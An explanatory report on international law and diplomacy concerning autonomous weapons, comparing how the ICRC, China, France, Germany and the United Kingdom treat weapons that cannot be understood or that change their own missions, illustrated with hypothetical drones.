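# Are weapons that cannot be understood, or that set their own goals, already illegal?

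## The weapons, the talks and the law

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person activates it, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Governments have been discussing limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and many of them have called two kinds unacceptable: weapons too complex for the people responsible for them to understand or predict, and weapons that can set their own goals, meaning that they can change their task, or the limits on it, without human approval.

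A weapon that cannot be understood does not necessarily set its own goals, and vice versa. Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks inside a five-kilometre square, for one hour, with at most two strikes. Those limits are the drone's mission parameters, and its software cannot alter them. The drone finds tanks with an image classifier, a program that has learned from many labelled photographs to sort pictures into "tank" and "not tank". No one can list in advance which pictures the classifier will get wrong. It might mistake a combine harvester for a tank when there is snow on the ground, and its makers might find this out only after the drone has destroyed one.

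Suppose a commander launches a second drone, with much cruder software, against tanks. Its program contains a short rule: after thirty minutes without a tank, add trucks to the target list, and after thirty more, add every moving vehicle. An engineer who reads the rule can predict to the minute when the drone will start attacking trucks. The drone still widens its own target list, and nobody approves the change when it happens. One could argue that the programmer approved it by writing the rule, but the commander did not, and anyone drafting a ban on self-set goals would have to decide whose approval counts. A drone that picks one tank out of three, by contrast, is choosing among targets that people have already defined.

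A weapon that went on learning in flight, and revised its target list as a result, would have both features at once.

### Weapons already in service

Autonomous weapons are older than artificial intelligence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how they work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. The weapon strikes when the measurements match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and usually does not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

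Landmines fit this description, and the ICRC counts them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The description also covers close-in weapon systems, the fast-firing guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and active protection systems, which destroy rockets just before they reach a tank. Some loitering munitions also qualify. These drones circle over an area until their sensors pick up a target, then dive into it. The ICRC excludes missiles that only steer themselves towards a target their operator has chosen, and software that only recommends targets to people.

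The states in the Geneva talks have worked with a similar description, which appears in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the draft of their Group of Governmental Experts on "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Under that draft, a weapon still counts even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets, or if someone uses it only to destroy objects. Minor (2025), in *Code and Conflict*, reported that states had disagreed during the drafting over whether a weapon must identify "and" select its targets, or whether either was enough. Requiring both covers fewer weapons. In an earlier working paper for the GGE on LAWS (2022), some states had emphasized instead that the operator has not identified a specific target before activation.

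Most armed forces have used these weapons cautiously. According to the ICRC, the weapons typically target missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and an operator who can call off the attack is almost always watching. Mines are the main exception. Minor found in May 2025 that, on the public evidence, humans still directly controlled target selection and firing in drones advertised as autonomous. By September 2026, The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. The two accounts need not conflict, since a ship's missile-defence gun fits the later description and has been in service for years.

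### Why machine learning makes behaviour harder to foresee

In an older weapon, engineers write down the condition that triggers a strike. With machine learning, they supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program sorts the examples correctly. Those numbers now contain the condition, but usually nobody can work out from them what it is. Engineers can test the program, but if it misclassifies two pictures in a hundred, they learn its error rate without learning which pictures it will get wrong next. Even that rate holds only if the battlefield resembles the test.

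Testing often does not show how a weapon will behave in combat. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) calls image-recognition systems "brittle", and they can fail unpredictably outside the laboratory. An enemy will also try to make them fail, with decoys, false signals or hacking, which is why the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Drones in a swarm react to one another, which can produce behaviour that no single drone shows in testing. A weapon that keeps learning after activation also differs somewhat from the tested version by the time it strikes.

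In this debate, predictability is how well the people responsible can anticipate what a weapon will do and what effects it will have in given circumstances. Explainability is how well people can say why a system produced a given output. A system can have one without the other. A landmine needs no artificial intelligence, and anyone can explain why it exploded, because it goes off when there is enough weight on the plate. But the soldier who lays it cannot say who will step on it, or in which year. A classifier that no one can explain may still behave very consistently in a narrow setting, such as telling incoming missiles from empty sky.

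### The talks in Geneva

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which opened for signature in 1981. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes it as a framework treaty with a general part, to which states add protocols on particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoriums on what he termed lethal autonomous robotics. The CCW's parties took up the subject at the suggestion of Brazil and France. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. The group is open to every party, and other states and campaign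 groups can attend.

The GGE adopts its reports by consensus, so a single objecting party can block one. Every sentence in an adopted report is therefore one that Russia, the United States, China, Austria and Pakistan could all accept. That makes it good evidence of common ground, but the need for consensus may also leave it vague where they disagree.

The best-known product of the early years is a set of 11 guiding principles, printed in full in the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019). The group had drafted ten by 2018, and in 2019 it added that the interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law. Under the others, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans keep responsibility for decisions to use them, "since accountability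 cannot be transferred to machines", and must operate them within a responsible chain of command. States must check the legality of new weapons, guard them against hacking, theft and proliferation, and assess risks during design and testing. They should consider whether the technology could help them comply with the law, and should not describe it as if it were human or hamper its peaceful uses. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate place for this work.

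None of the 11 guiding principles mentions predictability, explainability or a weapon that changes its own task, and none prohibits a weapon. The parties endorsed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The campaign organisation Article 36 (2019) objected that France and Germany were nonetheless presenting them elsewhere as a political declaration on autonomous weapons.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a firmer conclusion from the GGE's 2019 report. States must not use an autonomous weapon system if it is inherently indiscriminate, if by its nature it injures people more than any military purpose requires, or if it is otherwise incapable of lawful use. States have agreed on this ever since, but the rule leaves open which autonomous weapons, if any, meet these criteria.

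The parties also disagreed on what to do next. From 2018 they considered four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more work on how existing law applies, or nothing further, on the view that IHL already covers the matter. In 2021 the group could not even agree on how to record its discussions. Meanwhile, a growing number of states came to favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2023 the group adopted a report with some substance. According to Digital Watch's summary, states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. That year the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, with more than 160 countries in favour by Minor's count. The GGE spent the next three years on a draft text, which it adopted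 by consensus in September 2026, and in November a CCW Review Conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

### The legal rules

IHL comes from treaties and from custom, the settled practice that states follow because they regard it as law. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out most of the modern rules on attacks and weapons. Several military powers, including the United States, never joined it, so its rules can bind those states only as custom. Six rules matter most here.

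Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may attack only combatants, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. The status of a target can change quickly. A civilian truck is a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front, and a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target.

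Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test is what the attacker could foresee, so an unlucky outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify their targets, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off or pause an attack once it becomes clear that the attack would hit a protected target or do excessive harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances.

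Another rule bans indiscriminate weapons. A weapon is indiscriminate if its nature makes it impossible to aim at a particular military target, or impossible to keep its effects within the limits the law sets. The ICRC regards this ban as customary law, binding on every state.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that joined the protocol to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC holds that they must repeat this legal review if a later modification alters how the weapon functions, including a change that results from machine learning.

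Where no specific treaty rule applies, the Martens clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful.

The first three rules depend on somebody assessing a particular attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which particular object will trigger a strike. The ICRC says users must therefore assess every strike that could follow when they activate the weapon, across the whole area and period in which it is active. That is manageable for a gun guarding a warship for an hour, but may well be impossible for a drone that roams over a city for a day.

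### Unlawful weapons, unlawful uses and unacceptable weapons

A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who fires it at a civilian uses it unlawfully. The same distinction applies to autonomous weapons. No commander may use a weapon that is unlawful in itself anywhere, and a competent legal review should keep it out of the arsenal. If only a particular use is unlawful, the state may keep the weapon, and the people who planned or launched that attack are at fault.

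The ICRC decides whether a weapon is indiscriminate by asking whether armed forces can use it lawfully in all its normal or expected circumstances, but it judges whether an attack is indiscriminate by the circumstances of that attack. It gives the example of a weapon that strikes a certain type of troop carrier. If civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to set it off, activating it there is an indiscriminate attack. Activating the same weapon in an empty stretch of desert might be lawful.

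The two imaginary drones are harder to classify. Over that empty desert, the first, whose classifier mistakes harvesters for tanks, will find no harvesters, and the second, which adds trucks to its target list, will find only army trucks. Over farmland, either could kill civilians. Whether the first drone is unlawful in itself depends on how unpredictable it is and where its owners normally expect to use it. The second is harder still to judge, because none of the six rules mentions a weapon that changes its own task. A lawyer who wanted to call that feature unlawful would have to argue from its effects, or from what it prevents the commander from assessing.

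A government that calls a weapon "unacceptable" is making a political or moral judgement, which may or may not match the law. Anti-personnel landmines are an example. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their restrictions on mines. The following year a large majority of states, having concluded that restrictions were not enough, agreed a separate treaty that banned anti-personnel mines altogether. The ban binds only the states that joined it, so a state that accepted only the CCW restrictions can still lay such mines within those limits, however many other governments consider them unacceptable.

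The ICRC calls two kinds of autonomous weapons "unacceptable": those that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target human beings. It argues that existing law already rules out the unpredictable ones. It is more guarded about the legality of weapons that target people, saying it finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. It wants a treaty to prohibit both kinds, partly because states hold different views about what existing law requires.

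## China's list of unacceptable features

China also calls some autonomous weapons "unacceptable", but far fewer than the ICRC does. In April 2018 it submitted a position paper to the Geneva talks that listed five features: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and "evolution". Kania (2018) quoted and criticised the list within days in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The list appears again, with slightly different wording, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022).

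China used the list differently in the two papers. In 2018 the five features defined lethal autonomous weapon systems, so a weapon that lacked them did not count as one. In 2022 China left the general definition open and used the features to identify the autonomous weapons that states should prohibit. States would regulate the "acceptable" ones, which makes the 2022 proposal a version of the two-tier approach.

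### The five features

A weapon has the feature of lethality if it carries a charge or other means sufficient to kill. China wanted the talks to keep to "autonomous killing capabilities". It holds that a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, however autonomous it is, because its autonomy plays no part in the steps that lead to a strike. Lethality seems to depend on the payload rather than the intended target, so a drone sent to destroy empty vehicles would count as lethal if its warhead could kill a person.

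China defines autonomy as the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task". Kania pointed out that a weapon with even limited human involvement would not meet this description. "Absence" could mean that nobody intervenes or that nobody can. The first reading is more likely, since China lists impossibility of termination as a separate feature, for weapons that no one can stop once they have started.

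Indiscriminate killing means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". This is narrower than the legal idea of an indiscriminate weapon. A drone that looks for tanks but hits a harvester one time in three might well fail the legal test, because its owners cannot reliably direct it at a military objective. It would still lack China's feature, because what it attacks depends on what it detects. The customary ban on indiscriminate weapons already covers any weapon that has China's feature, because nobody can direct a weapon at a military objective if it kills regardless of targets.

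"Evolution" means that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations". It is the only one of the five features that relates to either of the two complaints governments make about autonomous weapons. Exceeding human expectations matches the complaint that people cannot predict the weapon. Expanding functions comes close to the complaint that weapons set their own goals, but a weapon can gain a function without changing its goal, as when a drone teaches itself to fly beneath tree cover while carrying out the same task.

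Evolution covers only a weapon that keeps learning after activation, so neither of the two imaginary drones described earlier would count as evolving. The first drone's classifier is opaque but learns nothing after launch, and the second drone widens its target list by a fixed rule that would not surprise anyone who had read it. China did not ask for a weapon's outputs to be explainable, and its 2022 paper does not contain the word "predictable".

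It is also unclear whose expectations count. Engineers who build a learning system expect it to change, and they probably expect some of the changes to surprise them. A commander who has never seen the training data may not expect it to change at all. A reader commenting on the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* raised a more technical doubt about programs with external memory. Such a program can store notes and act on them later, so its behaviour changes without any change to its trained parameters, and it is unclear from China's wording whether that counts as learning. China encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

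### Whether a weapon must have all five

China said a treaty should prohibit weapons "with all of the five characteristics" it listed. It never suggested that fewer than five would be enough. In the preceding paragraph, it wrote that the basic characteristics of unacceptable systems "should include but not limited to" the five. Taken alone, that phrase might mean that other features could also make a weapon unacceptable, which would widen the ban, or that an unacceptable weapon must have further features as well, which would narrow it.

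The English version that China (2022) circulated in July of that year was marked as an unofficial translation, so its wording deserves a little caution. But specialists read the list in the same way. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), treated the features as cumulative and reported that China had kept that threshold through the 2025 sessions of the GGE.

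China says an "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous but is always under human control. People can use it in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend it at any time, and it complies with distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would choose how to regulate such weapons. China also asked for training, human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life cycle, and "self-restraint" in research and development.

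Some weapons fit neither description. An ordinary buried landmine is lethal, it acts with no human involvement, the army that laid it cannot call it off from a distance, and it explodes under anyone who is heavy enough. But it does not learn, so it has only four of the five features and the ban would not cover it. It cannot be acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. China did not say what should happen to a weapon that fits neither category. One could argue that a state should not field anything that fails the test for acceptable weapons, but the treaty China described would not forbid it.

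### Two weapons tested against the list

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition at enemy air defences, and an operator can send an abort command until the last seconds of its dive. The army also has a swarm of forty drones that hunt artillery, and it can recall them by command. Between sorties, the drones pool their footage and retrain their classifier on it, and no engineer checks the result.

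| Feature | Loitering munition with an abort command | Swarm that retrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, if nobody intervenes during the mission | Yes, if nobody intervenes during the mission |
| Impossibility of termination | No | No, while the recall command works |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, it looks for a target profile | No, though its targets may shift |
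| Evolution | No | Yes, if it changes more than people expected |

The munition falls well outside the ban, and the abort command has little to do with that, because without it the munition would still look for a particular kind of target and would still not learn. The command matters more for whether the weapon is acceptable, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time". An enemy who jams the radio link removes that ability mid-mission. China included "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" among the things countries should consider when regulating these weapons, but it did not say whether an abort command that an enemy can block is good enough.

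Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reported that Israel had exported the Harpy, a loitering munition whose manufacturer calls it fully autonomous, to five countries, including China. Some analysts consider the Harpy a lethal autonomous weapon system, but under China's 2018 description it would be one only if it also killed regardless of targets and kept learning.

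The swarm is more troubling because its operators can recall it but may not understand it well enough to know when they should. Suppose that for two days most of the guns it destroys are standing next to fuel trucks. The retrained classifier comes to treat a fuel truck as a sign of a gun, and on the third day the swarm attacks a line of tankers on their way to a town. The recall command would have worked, but nobody had a reason to send it until the tankers were burning.

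This is what people worry about when they object to weapons they cannot understand, and the swarm arguably has the feature that China included to address that worry. The ban still doesn't cover it, because the swarm has a recall command and prefers some targets to others. Even if the army removed the recall command, the swarm would have only four of the listed features, like the landmine, and the ban still wouldn't cover it. The swarm might fail China's test for acceptable weapons, because a classifier that drifts from guns to tankers is hardly "reliable" and the attack may well breach the duty of distinction, which existing law already imposes.

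### The criticism that the ban would catch nothing

Probably no army would want a weapon with all five features, because it would kill its owner's soldiers as readily as the enemy's and nobody could switch it off. Kania concluded that banning such weapons could be symbolic, and that it would implicitly legitimise even fully autonomous systems that lacked one of the features. A weapon would be exempt if it had a failsafe to shut it down after a malfunction. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, likewise found that China supports a ban while promoting a narrow understanding of what it would cover. In a passage that *China's position on autonomous weapons* reproduces, they called the threshold "extremely high". Mako added that the ban would exclude many weapons that China is developing.

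China's armed forces have used a much broader definition than its diplomats. Kania found that the 2011 edition of the military's dictionary of terms defined an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that distinguishes its targets cannot kill "regardless of targets", so the diplomats' list does not cover the weapons the dictionary describes. Professor Jinghan Zeng told a UK Parliament committee that China was heavily invested in autonomous weapons and that its companies and research institutions were working on applications for air, land, sea and space.

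Critics also objected to the scope of the ban. On 13 April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) listed China among 26 states that favoured a ban. But the delegation told the campaign that it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, which would leave states free to develop and produce them. Also on 13 April, Kania noted, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

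A ban on use alone is worth more than it may seem, because China, as a party to Additional Protocol I, must carry out legal reviews of new weapons, and a clear ban on use would settle their result. But outsiders cannot see whether this happens because, as Mako pointed out, China discloses very little about its reviews. By 2022 China had dropped the explicit limit to use and proposed an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". However, the model it named was the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states from using or transferring those lasers but not from developing them.

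The claim that no weapon now being built fits China's list is probably true of the weapons outsiders know about, but nobody can confirm it for secret programmes. The blinding-laser protocol shows that states can usefully ban a weapon before armies have fielded it widely. But some armies plausibly wanted those lasers, and most of the law's existing rules did not obviously forbid them. The bigger problem with China's list is that it may cover only weapons that are already illegal. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, it must kill indiscriminately, which the law already forbids.

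### China's reasons

China argues in general that autonomy is harmful only at some steps of a strike. A strike involves observation, orientation, decision and action, and China wrote that a weapon with autonomous functions at some of these steps may not have indiscriminate effects. A general prohibition might therefore weaken countries' legitimate defences, and even their right to use the technology peacefully. China also worried that, because much of the technology has civilian uses, a broader discussion would lead to more disagreement between states and make any agreement less likely.

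The practical argument has some force in a forum where one party can block a decision. A modest ban that Russia and the United States would sign could do more good than an ambitious one they refuse. But it would need to forbid something that is now legal, and China once seemed to think that existing law left something to forbid. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported a binding protocol on the use of these weapons "to fill the legal gap". In November 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the talks, China said that states should prohibit systems that cannot meet the requirements of humanitarian law, and urged them not to "build the fence after the sheep are eaten". That test does not depend on a list of features, and a swarm that retrains itself could fail it.

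Chinese delegates whom Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed did not accept that the definition was narrow. They thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. This answers the critics on autonomy, but it does not explain why states should ban a weapon without human oversight only if it also kills indiscriminately.

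Kania suspected that China wanted to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while keeping its own options open. She also suggested that part of the position might be sincere, because the Chinese military prizes centralised control and hesitates to give even its human officers much freedom. It is therefore unlikely to want weapons that no one can stop, and China would probably lose little by renouncing them.

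### China's position since 2022

China has since attached conditions to its support for a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* recorded it saying in November 2023 that it would support an instrument once states shared an understanding of the definition and "conditions are ripe". Mako found the same formula in a 2024 Chinese statement, and nearly the same one in October 2025, when China told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". A country that insists on settling the definition first can hold out for a narrow one.

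On 6 November 2025 the First Committee voted on a resolution calling for the GGE to finish its draft elements. Mako reports that 156 states voted for it, the United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. In a working paper for the CCW's meeting that month, China (2025) stressed that military AI should comply with humanitarian law and keep harm to civilians low, and called its role in the GGE constructive. Mako found no new Chinese working paper in early 2026 and no change in China's tone.

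In September 2026, China then joined a consensus on a text that includes an agreed characterisation of these weapons, which gives states at least part of the shared understanding China had asked for. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records a preparatory meeting the following week, where Austria said that the text should become the basis for negotiating a protocol. China also welcomed the report, but asked only for "a mutually acceptable mandate for next step work".

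## France, Germany and the United Kingdom on weapons that set their own goals

France objects to a weapon that changes its own mission without human approval, whether or not it learns, while China's "evolution" feature covers weapons that learn more than people expected. The French government renounced such self-directing weapons in a speech on 5 April 2019, promising that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day", and later proposed in Geneva that other states do the same. Germany joined the proposal in 2021, and five more countries joined in 2022. The United Kingdom also renounced what it called autonomous weapons, but it used the term for a different kind of machine and later declined to define it.

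### The French distinction

France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), a working paper for the GGE, divides lethal autonomous weapons into two kinds. A "fully" autonomous weapon can act without human supervision or any dependence on a chain of command, by setting its own objectives or by modifying its initial programme or its "mission framework" without human validation. A "partially" autonomous weapon can also identify and attack targets by itself, but only after commanders have assessed the situation and assigned it those tasks within a specific framework. France wanted states to commit not to develop, acquire or use fully autonomous weapons, and to regulate partially autonomous ones through national measures such as legal reviews, testing and training.

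The imaginary drone that hunts tanks in a five-kilometre square is only partially autonomous by this standard, but many people would call it fully autonomous because nobody picks its targets after launch. Two French parliamentarians took roughly that view in July 2020, when they defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment.

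The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), requested by the armed forces minister, explains the reasoning behind the French position at length. The committee reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for a weapon that is programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use, and that can also compute decisions to act without any human commander assessing the situation. A commentary in War on the Rocks described the narrowness of this definition as its most important aspect.

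The committee argued that such a weapon would break the chain of command, go against military ethics and conflict with a constitutional principle that France must remain free to decide how to use its armed forces. It also argued that nobody could be sure the weapon would comply with IHL. Only this last reason would carry legal weight with another country.

The committee recognised that software never really gives itself rules. People write the rules of every autonomous system, "including the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules". Some experts therefore consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms. The crude drone, for example, adds trucks to its target list after thirty minutes because a programmer decided in advance that it should. The committee's guidelines suggest that the programmer's decision is not enough. Only the chain of command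 may change the targets of a mission in progress, and it must explicitly validate any new framework, even in an emergency. France's working paper sets a looser standard of "any human validation".

### From "own objectives" to "outside human control"

France and Germany submitted a joint paper, dated the same day as the French one, that uses a different test. Their *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) asks states to renounce fully autonomous weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". It does not mention weapons that set their own objectives, but it covers changes to the mission in its rules for weapons that states may keep. Under these rules, commanders must define or validate a precise set of parameters, including the objective, the type of targets and limits in time and space, and a human must approve "any substantial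 modification" of them.

The joint paper also calls for these permitted weapons to have a way to shut down or destroy themselves if they override their mission framework without human validation, unless that is technically impossible. It thus treats a departure from the mission as a fault that engineers should guard against, whereas France's own paper put weapons in the prohibited class because they could depart from the mission. The two papers are compatible if the ban covers weapons designed to change their missions and the safeguard covers weapons that do so by accident, but neither paper makes that distinction.

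The 2022 *Working paper* by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden kept the Franco-German test, with slightly different wording, and made it one tier of a two-tier approach. States would "outlaw" fully autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest.

The seven states also wrote that weapons which cannot comply with international law are already "de facto prohibited", and that weapons completely outside human control are "therefore" unlawful. If they are right, the United States and Russia are barred from using such weapons even if they never sign a new agreement. But the conclusion follows only if a weapon outside human control can never comply, and the states do not defend that premise. In 2021 France had made the weaker claim that such weapons could not provide "any sustainable assurance"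 of compliance. A weapon can lack that assurance and still hit only lawful targets, as the truck-adding drone would over a desert that contains only army vehicles.

The word "completely" makes the ban narrow. Weapons are usually launched under orders, and one could argue that a weapon launched that way is never completely outside a chain of command. In March 2024 another group of seven states (Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway) removed some of this doubt. Their proposal, which France (2024) attached to a submission to the UN Secretary-General, defines in brackets weapons completely outside human control as systems that can set their own objectives, or can modify their programme or mission framework without human validation. This restored the French definition of 2021, though Finland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden were not among the sponsors this time.

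The French submission is slightly inconsistent. Its definition would prohibit a weapon that can make any change to its mission framework without validation, but its rule for permitted weapons requires human approval only for "substantial" changes. Suppose a drone has an hour to patrol and can give itself two extra minutes to finish an approach. The definition prohibits this drone, but the rule implies that such a small change doesn't need human approval.

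### The British definition

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a guide for commanders and planning staff, drew the line differently, defining an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system uses that understanding and what it perceives to work out how to bring about a desired state. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still oversee it. An automated system follows predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. The ministry counted the Phalanx close-in weapon system as automated. It said that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any.

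Higher-level intent is the purpose behind an order. Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge so that a convoy can cross, and the convoy then turns towards a ford upstream. A lieutenant who understands the captain's intent will leave the bridge and guard the ford. A machine that did the same would be autonomous in the British sense because it understood what its commander wanted. If it left the bridge without asking, it would also be fully autonomous in the French sense, because it would have changed its mission framework. The truck-adding drone meets only the French definition. The British ministry would have called it automated because it does not understand intent.

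In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*, and wanted a new one within eight months. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics who gave evidence to the committee, told Army Technology that the ministry gave the impression autonomous weapons "are unlikely to exist for a long time, if ever". Ministers refused to change the definition, but the ministry later withdrew the document containing it.

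Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, advised a second Lords committee in April 2023 to keep "higher-level intent" out of any future definition. He thought that phrase set a very high, possibly unattainable standard and separated Britain from its allies. He recommended following the American definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

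By then the United Kingdom had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, which was the second committee's main criticism on this point. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), which summarises the committee's December 2023 report, called the absence surprising and said that a definition would help Britain make policy and take a full part in international talks. The committee proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention. It took the word "partially" and much of its meaning from the French vocabulary, but the tank-hunting drone that France calls partially autonomous would be fully autonomous under the Lords committee's definition.

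The UK government rejected the proposal in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It feared that campaigners and other states would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it called "a threat to UK Defence interests" during the war in Ukraine. It also objected that a definition based on what a system could do might include weapons whose users never let them act autonomously. In its view, existing law already prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee.

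Since then, British policy has rested on human control instead of a definition. The government says that people must have meaningful control over a weapon throughout its life cycle, through "context-appropriate human involvement", and that it opposes autonomous weapons that would operate in any other way. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), this involvement may mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operational parameters in advance. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, for example, may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react.

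This policy does not expressly rule out weapons that set their own goals, but it seems to do so by implication. If the only human control over a weapon is a set of parameters, a weapon that rewrites those parameters removes that control. The ministry's scale of autonomy supports this reading, since at its highest level a system makes independent decisions "within human-defined goals". But in the Lords debate reported in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), a speaker complained that the government apparently relied on NATO's definition of "autonomous", which left terms such as "goals" and "unpredictable" unclear.

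Britain has also preferred guidance over a ban in Geneva. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) describes Britain's March 2022 proposal for a document on how IHL applies to these weapons. The document would have identified characteristics that a weapon needs to comply with the law and others that are incompatible with it.

### What "setting its own goals" can mean

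The tank-hunting drone could depart from its commander's expectations in several ways, some much more serious than others.

An autonomous weapon ordinarily selects targets without changing its goal. For example, it might find three tanks and attack the one in the middle. The Lords committee's definition covers weapons that do this, but the French definition does not.

The drone might also fly around a storm. This changes the means but not the goal, as long as the detour stays within the commander's limits. If the commander had prescribed a corridor to keep the drone away from a hospital, leaving the corridor would break the mission framework. France's wording is a little careless here, because a route loaded before launch is arguably part of a weapon's "initial programme". France is very unlikely to have meant a ban on every change of route, which would cover many harmless drones.

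Widening the mission is more serious. If the drone finds no tanks, it might add trucks to its list, search the next valley or stay for a second hour. Each change exposes people and objects that the commander never considered. For example, the commander may have checked that the square contained no villages without checking the next valley. France's definition covers a weapon that can widen its mission without validation. The Franco-German test may not cover it, because a drone that has added trucks to its list can still be under human control if its operators are watching and can recall it.

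Finally, the drone might replace its task, which is the clearest case of a self-set goal. For example, it might stop looking for tanks and attack a bridge because its software calculates that destroying the bridge will do the enemy more damage.

| What the weapon can do without approval | France (2021) | France and Germany (2021), seven states (2022) | Older British definition (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
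| Choose one tank out of three | Not covered | Not covered | Only if it understands intent |
| Change its route within set limits | Probably not covered | Not covered | Only if it understands intent |
| Widen its targets, area or duration | Covered | Only if completely outside human control | Only if it understands intent |
| Replace its task | Covered | Only if completely outside human control | Only if it understands intent |

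The British column has the same entry in every row because the British definition concerns how a machine reaches a decision, regardless of what the decision changes. It could therefore cover a sophisticated drone that stayed within all its limits and exclude a crude one that exceeded them all.

Whether a weapon has replaced its task also depends on how the commander worded the order. A drone that attacks a bridge has taken on a new task if it was ordered to destroy tanks in the square, but it has only chosen its means if it was ordered to stop the enemy crossing the river. If the order is as vague as "win the battle", the drone could attack nearly anything without setting a goal of its own.

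A ban on weapons that set their own goals therefore achieves little unless commanders must also set precise goals. France's definition of a partially autonomous weapon refers to a "specific framework of action", and the Franco-German paper lists what that framework should contain. This safeguard also appears in the text that states agreed in September 2026.

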